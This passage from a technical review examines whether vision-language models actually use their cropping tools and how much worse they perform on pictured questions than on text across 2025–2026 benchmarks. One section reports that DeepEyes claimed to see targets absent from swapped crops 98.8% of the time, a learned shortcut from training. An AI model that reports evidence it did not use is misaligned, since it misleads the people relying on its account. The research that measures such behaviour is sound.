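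| Qwen3-VL-8B | No | 86.4 | 78.9 | 74.6 | 66.0 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Yes | 90.1 | 82.3 | 78.0 | 66.0 | 79.1 |
| ZwZ-8B | No | 91.1 | 84.4 | 82.0 | 69.9 | 81.9 |

(MME-RealWorld, a test on high-resolution photographs, has English and Chinese parts. The scores here are for English. In their own comparison with tool-using models, Wei and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B's Chinese score, 58.3, by mistake, which lowers its average to 69.1.)

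ZwZ-7B roughly matched Mini-o3, and ZwZ-8B scored almost 3 points higher than Qwen3-VL-8B did with its tool. Wei and colleagues also report that the ZwZ models were about ten times faster than the tool-using models. A model can evidently reach these scores without cropping while it answers.

It's less clear that the crops used to make the training data were essential. Wei and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B with the same reinforcement learning method on the questions published with DeepEyes, and separately on those published with Thyme, an open model that writes code to process images. The resulting models averaged 80.5% and 80.9% on the four tests above, about 1 point below ZwZ-8B and higher than the original model with its tool. ZwZ-8B's lead was much larger on ZoomBench, a set of 845 questions about small details, where it scored 58.1%, compared with 45.8% and 40.9% for the other two.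 However, Wei and colleagues built ZoomBench with the same procedure as their training data, so part of that lead may come from familiarity with the style of question.

ZwZ-8B's lead over the original model with its tool also reflects two differences, because ZwZ-8B had additional training and did not use the tool. To show that the tool has become unnecessary, researchers would need to give ZwZ-8B the tool as well and find no further gain.

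### Do the returned crops affect the answer?

Comparing accuracy with and without a tool doesn't show whether a model used a particular crop. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) addressed this by treating the answer as the end of a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what can influence what. The image and question can influence the answer directly. They also determine the tool call, which determines the crop, and the crop can influence the answer. The call itself can influence the answer too, without going through the crop. For example, writing "zoom in on the red helmet" might make a model more confident that the helmet is red, whatever the crop shows.

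#### Swapping every crop

Wang and colleagues first compared each model's answers when it used its tool with its direct answers. They then let each model use its tool but replaced every crop with one of the same shape from another part of the image. The table shows accuracy on V* and, for the runs with swapped crops, the share that reached the limit on tool calls.

| Model | Direct answer | Real crops | Random crops | Reached the call limit |
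|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 84.8% |

Random crops barely changed DeepEyes's accuracy on this benchmark, so its accuracy there didn't depend on what the crops showed. Thyme and Pixel Reasoner lost only 1 or 2 points on V*, but Pixel Reasoner lost 15 on MME-RealWorld.

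The other three models did look at the crops. They often wrote that the returned image didn't match their request and tried again until they reached the call limit, so many of their errors were missing answers. When Wang and colleagues made the models answer once their calls ran out, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below its level with real crops.

These large drops don't measure how much the models needed the tool, because repeatedly showing a model the wrong region is different from giving it no tool. Mini-o3 scored 82.3% when it answered directly, so it could have answered most of the questions without any crop.

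#### Swapping one crop

For a finer test, Wang and colleagues stopped a model just before and just after a crop and read the probabilities that it gave each answer option. They took the probability of the right option minus that of the most likely wrong one. They then compared the result after the real crop with the result after a random one, keeping everything the model had written the same:

visual evidence gain = difference after the real crop − difference after a random crop

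Suppose the difference is 0.3 before the call, 0.8 after the real crop and 0.5 after a random one. The real crop made the model more certain of the right answer by 0.5, but a random crop would have added 0.2, so the visual evidence gain is 0.3.

For DeepEyes on V*, a real crop produced an average rise of 0.41 and a random crop a rise of 0.36, so the visual evidence gain was only 0.05. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the rise was 0.20 with a real crop and almost zero with a random one.

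Wang and colleagues used these values to sort each model's runs on V* into four groups. In the first, the model made no call. In the second, which they call "calling without looking", the model was almost certain of the right answer before its first call, or no crop had a visual evidence gain of at least 0.01. The remaining runs had at least one helpful crop. In the third group, "calibrated", the model stopped at a sensible point, and in the fourth it kept calling unnecessarily.

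| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Helpful crop, too many calls | Helpful crop, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% |

By this measure, a crop helped in about 8% of DeepEyes's answers, 24% to 28% of the Qwen3-VL models' answers and 55% of Mini-o3's.

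The label "calling without looking" is too strong for some of these runs. It includes runs in which the model was already nearly certain and the crop was redundant, which is common for Qwen3-VL-8B. It also includes runs in which the crop pushed the model towards a wrong option, which produces a negative gain. The average visual evidence gain in Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers was −0.20, so the crops must have affected a larger share of answers than they helped.

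Wang and colleagues also report that most of the accuracy gained from tool use comes from the calibrated runs. On V*, for example, these runs account for 3.3 of the 5.5 points Mini-o3 gained. This follows partly from how these runs are defined, since a run counts as calibrated only if a crop moved the model towards the right answer.

#### Recognising a wrong crop

Zhao and colleagues replaced the first crop in each V* run with either one centred on the target or a random one that missed it, then checked whether the model wrote in its next step that the target was visible. They tested their own model, FaithTWI, along with DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and CodeV, an open model rewarded in training for zooming into the right region.

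| Model | Claimed to see an absent target | Failed to see a visible target |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTWI | 2.2% | 8.7% |

DeepEyes reported the target as visible almost regardless of what the crop showed, which agrees with how little random crops affected it in Wang and colleagues' test. CodeV made the opposite mistake, reporting the target as absent from crops that contained it, so training a model to crop the right place doesn't ensure that it recognises what is there. These written reports don't prove what influenced the answers, though. In one example, CodeV reported no target in a good crop, then zoomed in again and answered correctly.

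Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training to see when the problem arose. As the model's accuracy on V* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, it went from claiming to see the target in 51.7% of the crops that didn't contain it to claiming so in all of them. They suspect that too many training questions could be answered without zooming, so the model was rewarded whether or not it read the crop.

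#### Never returning a crop

The models in these tests were trained with crops, so the swap itself may have affected their results, in addition to the missing detail. Shao and colleagues avoided that problem by removing the crops from training too. Their version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TextCall, receives the original image and writes an ordinary tool call, but the call returns only a short note that the image output was skipped.

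After training on 65,000 examples, TextCall scored 78.0% on V*, and a matched model that received real crops scored 78.5%. Across six benchmarks, TextCall averaged 71.2% and the matched model 69.8%. Shao and colleagues conclude that the text of the call, which states where to look and what to look for, produces most of the benefit usually credited to the crop.

But neither model did better than the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B it started from, which scored 80.6% on V* and averaged 73.9% over the same six benchmarks without any tool. Crops were unnecessary in this experiment, where learning to crop hadn't raised accuracy above direct answering, but the result doesn't show whether a model such as Mini-o3, which gains from its tool, could also do without them.

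Shao and colleagues also tested Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, on 1,000 of the training questions. It got 51.2% right from the question alone, 73.5% with the image, and 73.1% when the image was replaced by the reasoning and crop coordinates that another model had written before its first crop. The text helped about as much as the image, but the model that wrote it had seen the whole image and may have described part of the answer. With both the image and the text, Gemini got 79.4%, about 6 points more than with the text alone.

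### Training on questions that need a crop

If models learn to ignore their crops when trained on easy questions, training on harder ones should make the tool more useful. For FaithTWI, also built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Zhao and colleagues generated questions about small objects and recorded the region that contained each answer. During training, they tested the current model on each question with the whole image alone and again with the correct crop added. They kept the question only if the crop raised accuracy by a set amount, so the selection changed as the model improved. The model also received a small reward for answering without the tool when it could reliably do so.

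On HR-Bench 8K, FaithTWI's accuracy rose during this training from 62.4% to 77.3% with the tool available, and from 68.8% to 71.5% without it. Having the tool available lowered accuracy by 6.4 points before training and raised it by 5.8 points afterward. By Ma and colleagues' formula, the tool accounts for 12.2 of the 14.9 points gained, and the model's intrinsic improvement accounts for the other 2.7. About half of the tool's share again came from removing an initial penalty, but the final benefit is nearly three times the 2.0 points that Qwen2.5-VL averaged in Ma and colleagues' experiment.

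This result comes from one benchmark, chosen here because Zhao and colleagues report both scores for it, and its very large images favour cropping. Even so, the result shows that intrinsic gains don't always dominate in models that crop. That depends on whether the training questions reward the model for using its visual input.

Simply rewarding a model for cropping doesn't have this effect. When Ma and colleagues added a small bonus for correct answers that included a tool call, Qwen2.5-VL corrected more failures after calls but also gave more wrong answers to questions it would have answered correctly without the tool.

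FaithTWI also outscored ZwZ-7B, which starts from the same model but never crops, by 4.0 points on HR-Bench 8K and 4.1 on HR-Bench 4K. The two models scored about the same on MME-RealWorld. Wei and colleagues accept that cropping can supply new information when an image has to be shrunk before encoding. They encoded their training images at full resolution, where a crop mostly makes detail that is already encoded easier to use.

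### Larger models and other tools

Nearly all the models in these experiments are open and have between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues couldn't audit o3 because OpenAI doesn't let outsiders replace the model's crops or read its answer probabilities. Results can also vary between models of similar size. The newer of the two Qwen models gained more from its tool than the older one, both before and after training.

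Larger models still benefit from a good crop. Wei and colleagues tested several on ZoomBench, first with the full image and then with the region that contains the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rose from 47.2% to 70.1%, and Gemini-3-Flash from 59.3% to 78.3%. These gains are upper limits on what cropping could add, because the researchers supplied the right region, which a model using the cropping tool would have to find itself.

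Other tools may behave differently from cropping, but what the code does matters more than whether the model writes code. Thyme writes code and was almost unaffected by random crops on V*. An enlarged picture still has to go through the vision encoder, whereas a program can return facts as text, which is probably why Python helped o3 so much on ConceptARC. None of the 2026 experiments applied Ma and colleagues' decomposition to a tool that returns facts as text.

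### What "intrinsic" leaves undecided

An intrinsic gain is one that appears without the tool. It could come from better perception, better verbal reasoning, or familiarity with the test. Familiarity is a real possibility in Ma and colleagues' experiment because more than a quarter of their training questions came from the training data for Mini-o3, whose developers also made VisualProbe, the source of three of the six benchmarks. Ma and colleagues removed training images that closely resembled test images, but the training and test questions could still be similar in style.

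The vision encoder stayed frozen, so the gain can't have come from better image encoding. The language model must have become better either at using the same visual information or at answering in some other way. Most of the benchmark questions are about a simple visual fact and need little reasoning, so better use of the image is the more likely explanation.

Wei and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on ZoomBench with both full images and supplied crops, to separate finding a detail from interpreting it. Training raised accuracy from 37.9% to 58.1% on full images and from 63.1% to 73.4% on crops, where the model does not have to search. The gain on crops is about half of the 20-point gain on full images, and the rest seems to come from finding the right region more often. The gain on crops might reflect better recognition or more practice with this kind of question.

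Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Once Is Enough*, show that a model can fail to use detail it has already encoded. Partway through the language model's layers, their method keeps the visual tokens that receive the most attention from the question and compresses the rest into a coarse summary of the background. This leaves less irrelevant material for the later layers to process. Without training or cropping, the method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on V* and the two HR-Bench tests from 72.5% to 79.1%. The average improvement across five models was only about 3 points per benchmark, and the method can't restore detail that the encoder lost.

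Mao and colleagues' result fits the earlier back-patching experiments, in which moving image vectors to earlier layers also improved accuracy. It also makes perception harder to separate from reasoning. If perception means extracting facts from the image, losing a detail in the middle layers is a failure of perception, even though the same layers carry out the reasoning.

Researchers could help settle the question by testing Ma and colleagues' checkpoints trained without a tool on single visual facts and on matched text and image problems, as MathLens does for geometry. If accuracy rose on the visual facts but did not change on the text problems, that would point to better perception. If it also rose on the text problems, at least part of the intrinsic gain would have to come from something other than perception.

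## The size of the gap across recent models, 2025 to 2026

Tests of cropping and zooming seldom compare images with text, so the gap in recent models has to be measured with paired tests. Several appeared between December 2025 and September 2026. TokenSwap, from July 2026, covers the most models, and the gaps it measures are much smaller for the strongest recent models than for those of 2024. However, the same model's gap is often very different on other tests.

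### TokenSwap on 42 models

Hua and colleagues took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and replaced some of the words with pictures. The resulting test has 1,516 questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each. All 42 models tested did worse with the pictures, by an average of 19.6 points. The gap ranges from 4.2 points for Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. Claude Opus 4.6 (5.7) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (6.2) have the next smallest gaps.

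Most of the loss comes from recognising things rather than reading words. When Hua and colleagues replaced the pictures of things with pictures of the written words, six of the nine models they tried lost less than 2 points compared with text. GPT-5.1 scored 98.0% from text, 97.6% with pictures of words and 90.3% with pictures of things. Two weaker models, InternVL3-1B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, fell almost to chance even with pictures of words.

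People misidentified about one in ten of the pictures, and these may cause much of the remaining gap for the strongest models. If they were spread evenly, more than a third of the questions would contain at least one, although the surrounding words would often make the meaning clear. On 376 questions, models also scored 4.6 points lower on average with images from a web collection than with generated ones, which tend to be less cluttered. A gap of 4 to 8 points may therefore be close to the smallest that this test can measure.

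### Successive releases in the same family

The table follows four families through successive releases. The last column corrects for the 25% that guessing would score. (Some gaps differ by 0.1 from the subtraction because of rounding.)

| Model | Text | Image | Gap | Chance-corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 76.7 | 29.4 | 47.4 | 92% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 75.6 | 38.2 | 37.4 | 74% |
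| InternVL3-8B | 78.8 | 51.1 | 27.6 | 51% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70.4 | 48.1 | 22.3 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.7 | 52.9 | 14.8 | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.2 | 57.1 | 21.1 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 69.3 | 22.0 | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 76.1 | 16.4 | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 95.2 | 85.6 | 9.6 | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.2 | 88.7 | 8.5 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8 | 88.8 | 8.0 | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.6 | 91.4 | 6.2 | 9% |
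| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.4 | 88.5 | 7.0 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5 | 88.4 | 4.2 | 6% |

The gap shrank most clearly in InternVL, where the image score rose by almost 22 points over two generations while the text score rose by only 2. None of these three models is a reasoning model, so the gap can shrink substantially without reasoning training. The gap also shrank in the larger versions, from 32.0 points for InternVL2.5-78B to 25.8 for InternVL3-78B.

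The GPT models also improved steadily. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, neither of which is a reasoning model, the image score rose by 6.8 points and the text score by 1.2. GPT-5 narrowed the gap further, but it is a reasoning model, so better vision may not be the only reason. GPT-5.1 has a slightly smaller gap than GPT-5.2 (7.7 points), but the difference is within sampling error.

The gap follows no steady trend across the Qwen models. Qwen3-VL-8B answered more image questions correctly than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but its text score improved more, so the gap widened again. Among the 72-billion-parameter models, the gap was 17.4 points for Qwen2-VL and 17.8 for Qwen2.5-VL.

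Gemini 3 Flash set its record because its text score was lower. It did no better with pictures than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it scored 2.9 points lower from text. That text score may not reflect its ability, because on a second version of the test, made with a different filter, it scored 98.3% from text and had a gap of 7.7 points. In the cheaper Flash-Lite line, the gap grew instead, from 13.8 points in version 2.5 to 19.5 in version 3.1.

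A small gap between high scores can also mean a large proportional increase in errors. Claude Opus 4.6 got 1.6% of the questions wrong from text and 7.4% with pictures, more than four times as many.

### How much of the difference comes from reasoning training?

On TokenSwap, the gap averages 10.1 points for reasoning models and 25.5 for the others. Hua and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how reasoning models are trained. But reasoning models also tend to be newer, and most of those tested are proprietary.

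The published averages match if the reasoning group contains 16 models: every GPT-5, Gemini and Claude model on the list, plus two from Qwen and two from GLM, a Chinese open-model family. Dividing the 42 models by both reasoning and availability gives these average gaps.

| | Reasoning | Not reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 9.1 (12 models) | 22.0 (4 models) |
| Open | 13.0 (4 models) | 26.1 (22 models) |

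The difference is about 13 points in both rows, so proprietary models' better results explain little of it. Age is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the four proprietary models without reasoning training are versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and many of the open ones date from 2024.

The Qwen3-VL siblings, here labelled "Instruct" and "Thinking", offer a closer comparison.

| Model | Text | Image | Gap | Chance-corrected gap |
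|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B Instruct | 70.7 | 52.3 | 18.4 | 40% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B Thinking | 88.9 | 78.0 | 10.9 | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 78.2 | 57.1 | 21.1 | 40% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 92.8 | 80.8 | 12.0 | 18% |

(Hua and colleagues' running text gives the last gap as 12.4.) The Thinking models' gaps are 7.5 and 9.1 points smaller, roughly half the 15.4-point difference between all reasoning models and all others. Their image scores rose by about 24 to 26 points, more than their text scores, so the ceiling on text scores can't explain the whole change.

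A smaller test used 73 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, with an average of 6.2 pictures each. Qwen3-VL-4B Instruct had a gap of 32.9 points, and the Thinking version had a gap of 22.0. Claude Opus 4.6 had a gap of 4.1 points, or three questions.

TokenSwap leaves most words in place, so the Thinking models may be better at using the rest of the question and the answer options to work out what an unclear picture stands for. Hua and colleagues didn't test how well the two versions name the pictures without the surrounding text.

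#### Step-by-step prompts and larger models

Prompting non-reasoning models to reason step by step didn't reliably narrow the gap. Hua and colleagues tried this with three models, with and without worked examples. The prompts raised both text and image scores, but step-by-step reasoning widened the gap by about 3 points for Qwen3-VL-4B Instruct and narrowed it by about as much for the 8B version. Both gaps remained much larger than those of the Thinking models.

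The scoring rules differed slightly between prompts. The standard prompt asked for only a letter, and Hua and colleagues marked a response correct if either its first or last valid letter was right. With step-by-step prompts, they counted only the letter after "Final Answer". The difference should matter little for models that follow instructions, but it gives a rambling answer to the standard prompt two chances to be right.

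Training compute seemed to matter less than reasoning training. Among open non-reasoning models with published estimates, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gap only 2.8 points smaller, and compute explained about a quarter of the variation. But the floor effect probably hides some of the benefit of size. LLaVA-OneVision's gap grows from 16.2 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 40.9 at 7 billion and 45.8 at 72 billion, because the smallest model does poorly even from text. After correcting for chance, the loss falls from about 100% to 89% and then 70%. Hua and colleagues' relative gap partly corrects for the floor effect. On that measure, compute explains 81% of the variation, and a tenfold increase reduces the gap by 7.9 percentage points, which they still consider a modest gain for so much more compute.

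### How one model's successes shaped TokenSwap

A question passed the filter only if Gemini 2.0 Flash answered it correctly from text, failed when the words replaced by pictures were deleted, and succeeded when model-written captions of the pictures took the place of those words.

Each condition may bias the gap. Choosing questions that Gemini can answer from text probably favours the text scores of models with similar strengths. Choosing questions that depend on the replaced words makes a failure to recognise a picture more likely to cause a wrong answer than in an ordinary question. Using captions to remove pictures that a model can't describe tends to narrow the gap. It may also favour Google's models, particularly since Gemini generated the pictures.

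To check for this bias, Hua and colleagues repeated the last two steps with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which left 1,390 questions. They tested nine models on both versions.

| Model | Gap, Gemini filter | Gap, GPT filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B Thinking | 10.9 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.4 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B Instruct | 18.4 | 19.5 |
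| InternVL3-1B | 21.8 | 23.1 |
| InternVL3-78B | 25.8 | 30.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 40.9 | 44.6 |

The models stayed in the same order, so the broad comparison seems sound, but the gap sizes changed in a way that suggests each filter favours its own company's models. Gemini 3 Flash's lead over GPT-5.1 shrank from 3.5 points to 0.8, and the two OpenAI models had the smallest changes of the nine. With the GPT filter, the three strongest models each have gaps of about 8 points, too close to separate.

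### Training on swapped words

Replacing words with pictures during training reduced the gap. Hua and colleagues replaced words in the user's requests from a collection of text instructions and left the answers unchanged, producing about 117,000 examples with an average of 1.75 pictures each. They added these to the usual training data for Qwen2-VL-7B and trained a second copy of the model on the same examples as plain text.

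With generated pictures, the gap was 23.2 points for a model trained on neither dataset, 16.7 after training on the swapped data, and 26.8 after training on the plain text. The extra text alone therefore widened the gap. Chung and colleagues saw a similar widening when they tracked models trained on long text-only solutions.

The next table shows the results of repeating the experiment on InternVL3-8B with 12% of the data.

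| Extra training data | Text | Image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 43.8 | 30.3 |
| Plain text | 75.3 | 42.9 | 32.4 |
| Words swapped for pictures | 74.8 | 51.8 | 23.0 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the image score, but some of it could reflect familiarity with the format, because the training and test pictures were made by a similar procedure. Scores on ordinary image benchmarks hardly changed. Training on swapped pictures of objects also raised accuracy at reading photographed words from 90.0% to 92.0%, but training on photographed words didn't improve accuracy on the object pictures.

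### Gaps on rendered questions

Two other tests turn questions into pictures of printed text, so the model mainly has to read.

#### REST

van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, built REST from three public question sets and a new set of simple simultaneous equations. The model answers each question three times, from text, from an image and from a mixture of the two. It also transcribes the image. The main results use only questions that the model transcribed correctly, which removes most plain reading errors from the gap.

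The 15 models include GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The rest are open models from the Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3, Gemma 3, Mistral, DeepSeek-VL2 and Phi families. The table shows accuracy for six of them on REST's MMLU questions, and how often each model's three answers agreed across all four question sets.

| Model | Text | Image | Gap | Same answer all three times |
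|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 89.3 | 87.8 | 1.5 | 90.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.1 | 85.1 | 5.0 | 90.3 |
| InternVL3-14B | 82.9 | 83.0 | −0.1 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.6 | 72.9 | −0.3 | 64.6 |
| Phi-3.5 | 61.1 | 32.5 | 28.6 | 19.4 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B has practically no gap in accuracy, but its answer often changes with the format. On the equations, it scored 48.0% from text and 48.7% from images, but gave the same answer to all three versions of a question only 24.7% of the time. That is more than the 11% expected if it got each version right independently. Some of this disagreement might also appear between two differently worded text prompts, so it can't all be attributed to images.

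van Sprang and colleagues conclude that models inherently do better with text, even on new questions that are easy to read. Their equation results support this only weakly, because six of the 15 models scored higher from images. InternVL3-2B rose from 14.0% with text to 33.3% with images, for example. The evidence is stronger across all four question sets, where text had a clear average advantage.

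The researchers also made a harder version, REST+, which shows each of 1,085 MMLU questions in ten versions with different fonts, resolutions and colours. Of the questions that it answered correctly in at least one version, even the best model got 30.2% wrong in another. Resolution and colour affected accuracy, but font didn't. Sun and colleagues found that font had a very large effect, probably because they also counted questions that the model had misread.

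#### VISTA-Bench

*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested about 30 models on 1,500 questions, each either typed or rendered as an image. In 500 of them, the whole problem is text. The other 1,000 are about a separate picture, such as a photograph, which the model sees in both versions, so the gap doesn't include the difficulty of understanding the picture.

| Model | Typed question | Rendered question | Gap |
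|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9 | 80.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5 | 57.8 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 79.6 | 75.5 | 4.1 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 71.9 | 58.2 | 13.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 44.3 | 27.6 | 16.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.5 | 28.0 | 25.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 60.1 | 50.0 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.3 | 51.7 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.1 | 52.3 | 6.7 |
| Ovis2-8B | 58.9 | 47.7 | 11.3 |
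| Ovis2.5-9B | 66.4 | 57.7 | 8.7 |

LLaVA-1.5 scored too low on the 2024 tests to serve as a baseline. Here it could answer some typed questions, but both it and LLaVA-OneVision scored close to chance on rendered ones. The gap between typed and rendered scores was larger for LLaVA-OneVision only because it was better with typed text. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 was the first of the three to score well above chance on rendered questions.

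The gap also narrowed from Ovis2 to Ovis2.5, two generations of another open family. It widened from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to Qwen3-VL-8B because text scores rose faster than image scores, as also happened on TokenSwap.

GPT-5.2 scored a surprising 10 points below Qwen3.5 on typed questions. It may have run with little or no reasoning, which could also have affected the gap between its text and image scores, so that 11.7-point gap shouldn't be taken as the best the model can do.

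MiMo-VL-7B-RL, an open model from Xiaomi, has the smallest gap, at 0.3 points. The version before its final reinforcement learning stage had a gap of 2.3 points. The gap narrowed because the score on typed questions fell from 64.5% to 61.9%, while the score on rendered questions fell only from 62.2% to 61.6%.

Liu and colleagues also used separate text-recognition software to convert the rendered questions back into text. With the best program, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 56.0%, about halfway between its scores on rendered and typed questions. InternVL3.5-8B recovered about three quarters of its loss. The researchers suggest that the remaining loss isn't a reading problem, but the software can also make mistakes, particularly with formulas and layout.

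#### Rendered mathematics

*VisTIRA* (2026) reports gaps on NuminaMath, a collection of math problems. GPT-5 scored 79.9% with text and 73.9% with images, a gap of 6.0 points, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a gap of 5.4 points. The gaps were smaller for Qwen3-VL-2B (2.2 points) and Qwen3-VL-4B (1.1 points).

This is weak evidence of progress between Qwen generations. The researchers tested the Qwen3-VL models on a random subset of 814 problems and the other two models on the full set of about 5,000. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 86.5% from text, well above GPT-5. That is hard to explain by chance in a random sample, so the test conditions may have differed in some other way. The Qwen3-VL scores are also closer to the maximum.

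### Gaps on puzzles and sequences of shapes

Two other paired tests from 2026 require more than reading a printed question. One is CrossMath, a benchmark from *Do Vision-Language Models Truly Perform Vision Reasoning?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The model has to fill in missing numbers in equations that cross on a grid like words in a crossword. Each puzzle comes as a picture, as a text table and as both together. People checked that the versions of all 250 test puzzles matched.

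Models did best with text alone, worse with text and picture together, and worst with the picture alone. Xu and colleagues conclude that models reason mainly from text and make little real use of what they see. Misread pictures may be a simpler explanation for some of the results, since one misread digit can spoil a chain of equations, and a misread picture could also conflict with correct text when the model has both. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B on puzzles shown only as pictures, and they report that this raised accuracy in all three formats and effectively closed the gap.

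*TwinICL* (Xue, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn a rule from examples. It uses sequences made from 12 simple shapes and 38 rules, such as "name the second shape" or "reverse the order". The model sees up to 16 examples with their answers and must apply the unstated rule to a new sequence. The shapes appear either as words or as a clean picture, and the answers are always text.

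The main test covers three Qwen3.5 models and three of Google's Gemma 4 models, all without extended reasoning. With 16 examples, the gap between image and text performance averages 20 points across the six models. The table gives their average accuracy over the 38 tasks, calculated from the results for each group of tasks.

| Model | Text | Image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 68 | 39 | 29 |
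| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 59 | 30 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 61 | 40 | 21 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 41 | 26 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 42 | 30 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 49 | 37 | 12 |

The smallest models had fairly small gaps, largely because they often failed to find the rule even from text. Some tasks were also too hard in both formats. For example, all six models stayed near the 50% expected from guessing when they had to tell whether two neighbouring shapes matched.

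#### Stating the rule and allowing longer reasoning

Xue and colleagues studied five tasks with large gaps, using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They first gave the models the rule and only the sequence to solve. GPT-5.4 scored 100% from text and 81% from images, a gap of 19 points. With 16 examples instead of the rule, its gap shrank to 8.4 points because its text score dropped to 67.8%. On the task of moving the first two shapes to the end, it scored 100% from text and 83% from images when it was given the rule, but 13% and 19% when it had to find the rule itself. The gap can therefore be small on a hard task even if the model has a problem with images that shows up on an easier one.

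They then added help in stages to the version with examples and no stated rule.

| Help given | GPT-5.4, text | GPT-5.4, image | Qwen3.5, text | Qwen3.5, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 59.4 | 64.8 | 38.2 |
| Instruction to look for a shared rule | 84.2 | 73.6 | 65.8 | 34.2 |
| Also longer reasoning | 100.0 | 99.0 | 94.6 | 61.8 |
| Also the names of the pictured shapes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.6 | 97.0 |

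Longer reasoning almost removed GPT-5.4's gap but not Qwen3.5's. Qwen3.5 gained about 28 points in each format, so its gap stayed near 33 points until the researchers supplied the shape names. The recovery was expected, since those names give the model the text version alongside the picture, but it confirms that Qwen3.5 could apply the rules once it had the right shapes.

These results complicate TokenSwap's comparison of Qwen3-VL models, where the gap was much smaller in the reasoning versions. Longer reasoning may help more when the context contains clues. Surrounding words can help a model guess that a picture shows a gas tank, but the other shapes in a random sequence provide little help in identifying a heart. TokenSwap also compares separately trained models, while TwinICL compares the same model with reasoning on and off.

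### Why the tests disagree

The next table lists the gaps of seven models on different tests. In the last column, the figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-5 come from *VisTIRA*, the figure for Qwen3-VL-8B from Lau and colleagues, and the figure for GPT-5.2 from Sun and colleagues. Each source used a different set of problems.

| Model | TokenSwap | SEAM | VISTA-Bench | Rendered mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
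| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.8 | −4.7 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.1 | – | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5 | 9.6 | 17.2 | – | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.5 | – | 11.7 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | – | 1.6 | – |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 16.1 | – | 3.1 | – |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 40.9 | – | 25.5 | – |

Much of the disagreement between tests comes from the different visual skills they require. Qwen3-VL-8B and GLM-4.1V read print well but struggle to recognise pictures of things. GPT-5 does fairly well on TokenSwap but has trouble with SEAM's sheet music and network drawings. Developers have probably trained models on far more printed pages than sheet music.

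The floor effect doesn't seem to explain the near-zero correlation between TokenSwap's gaps and SEAM's. Three of the eight shared models scored below 40% from text on SEAM, so their gaps there mean little, but the correlation among the other five is still only about −0.2. Five models are too few to be sure. TokenSwap and VISTA-Bench also share eight models, and their gaps correlate at about 0.8, but the correlation falls to about 0.3 without LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which does badly on both.

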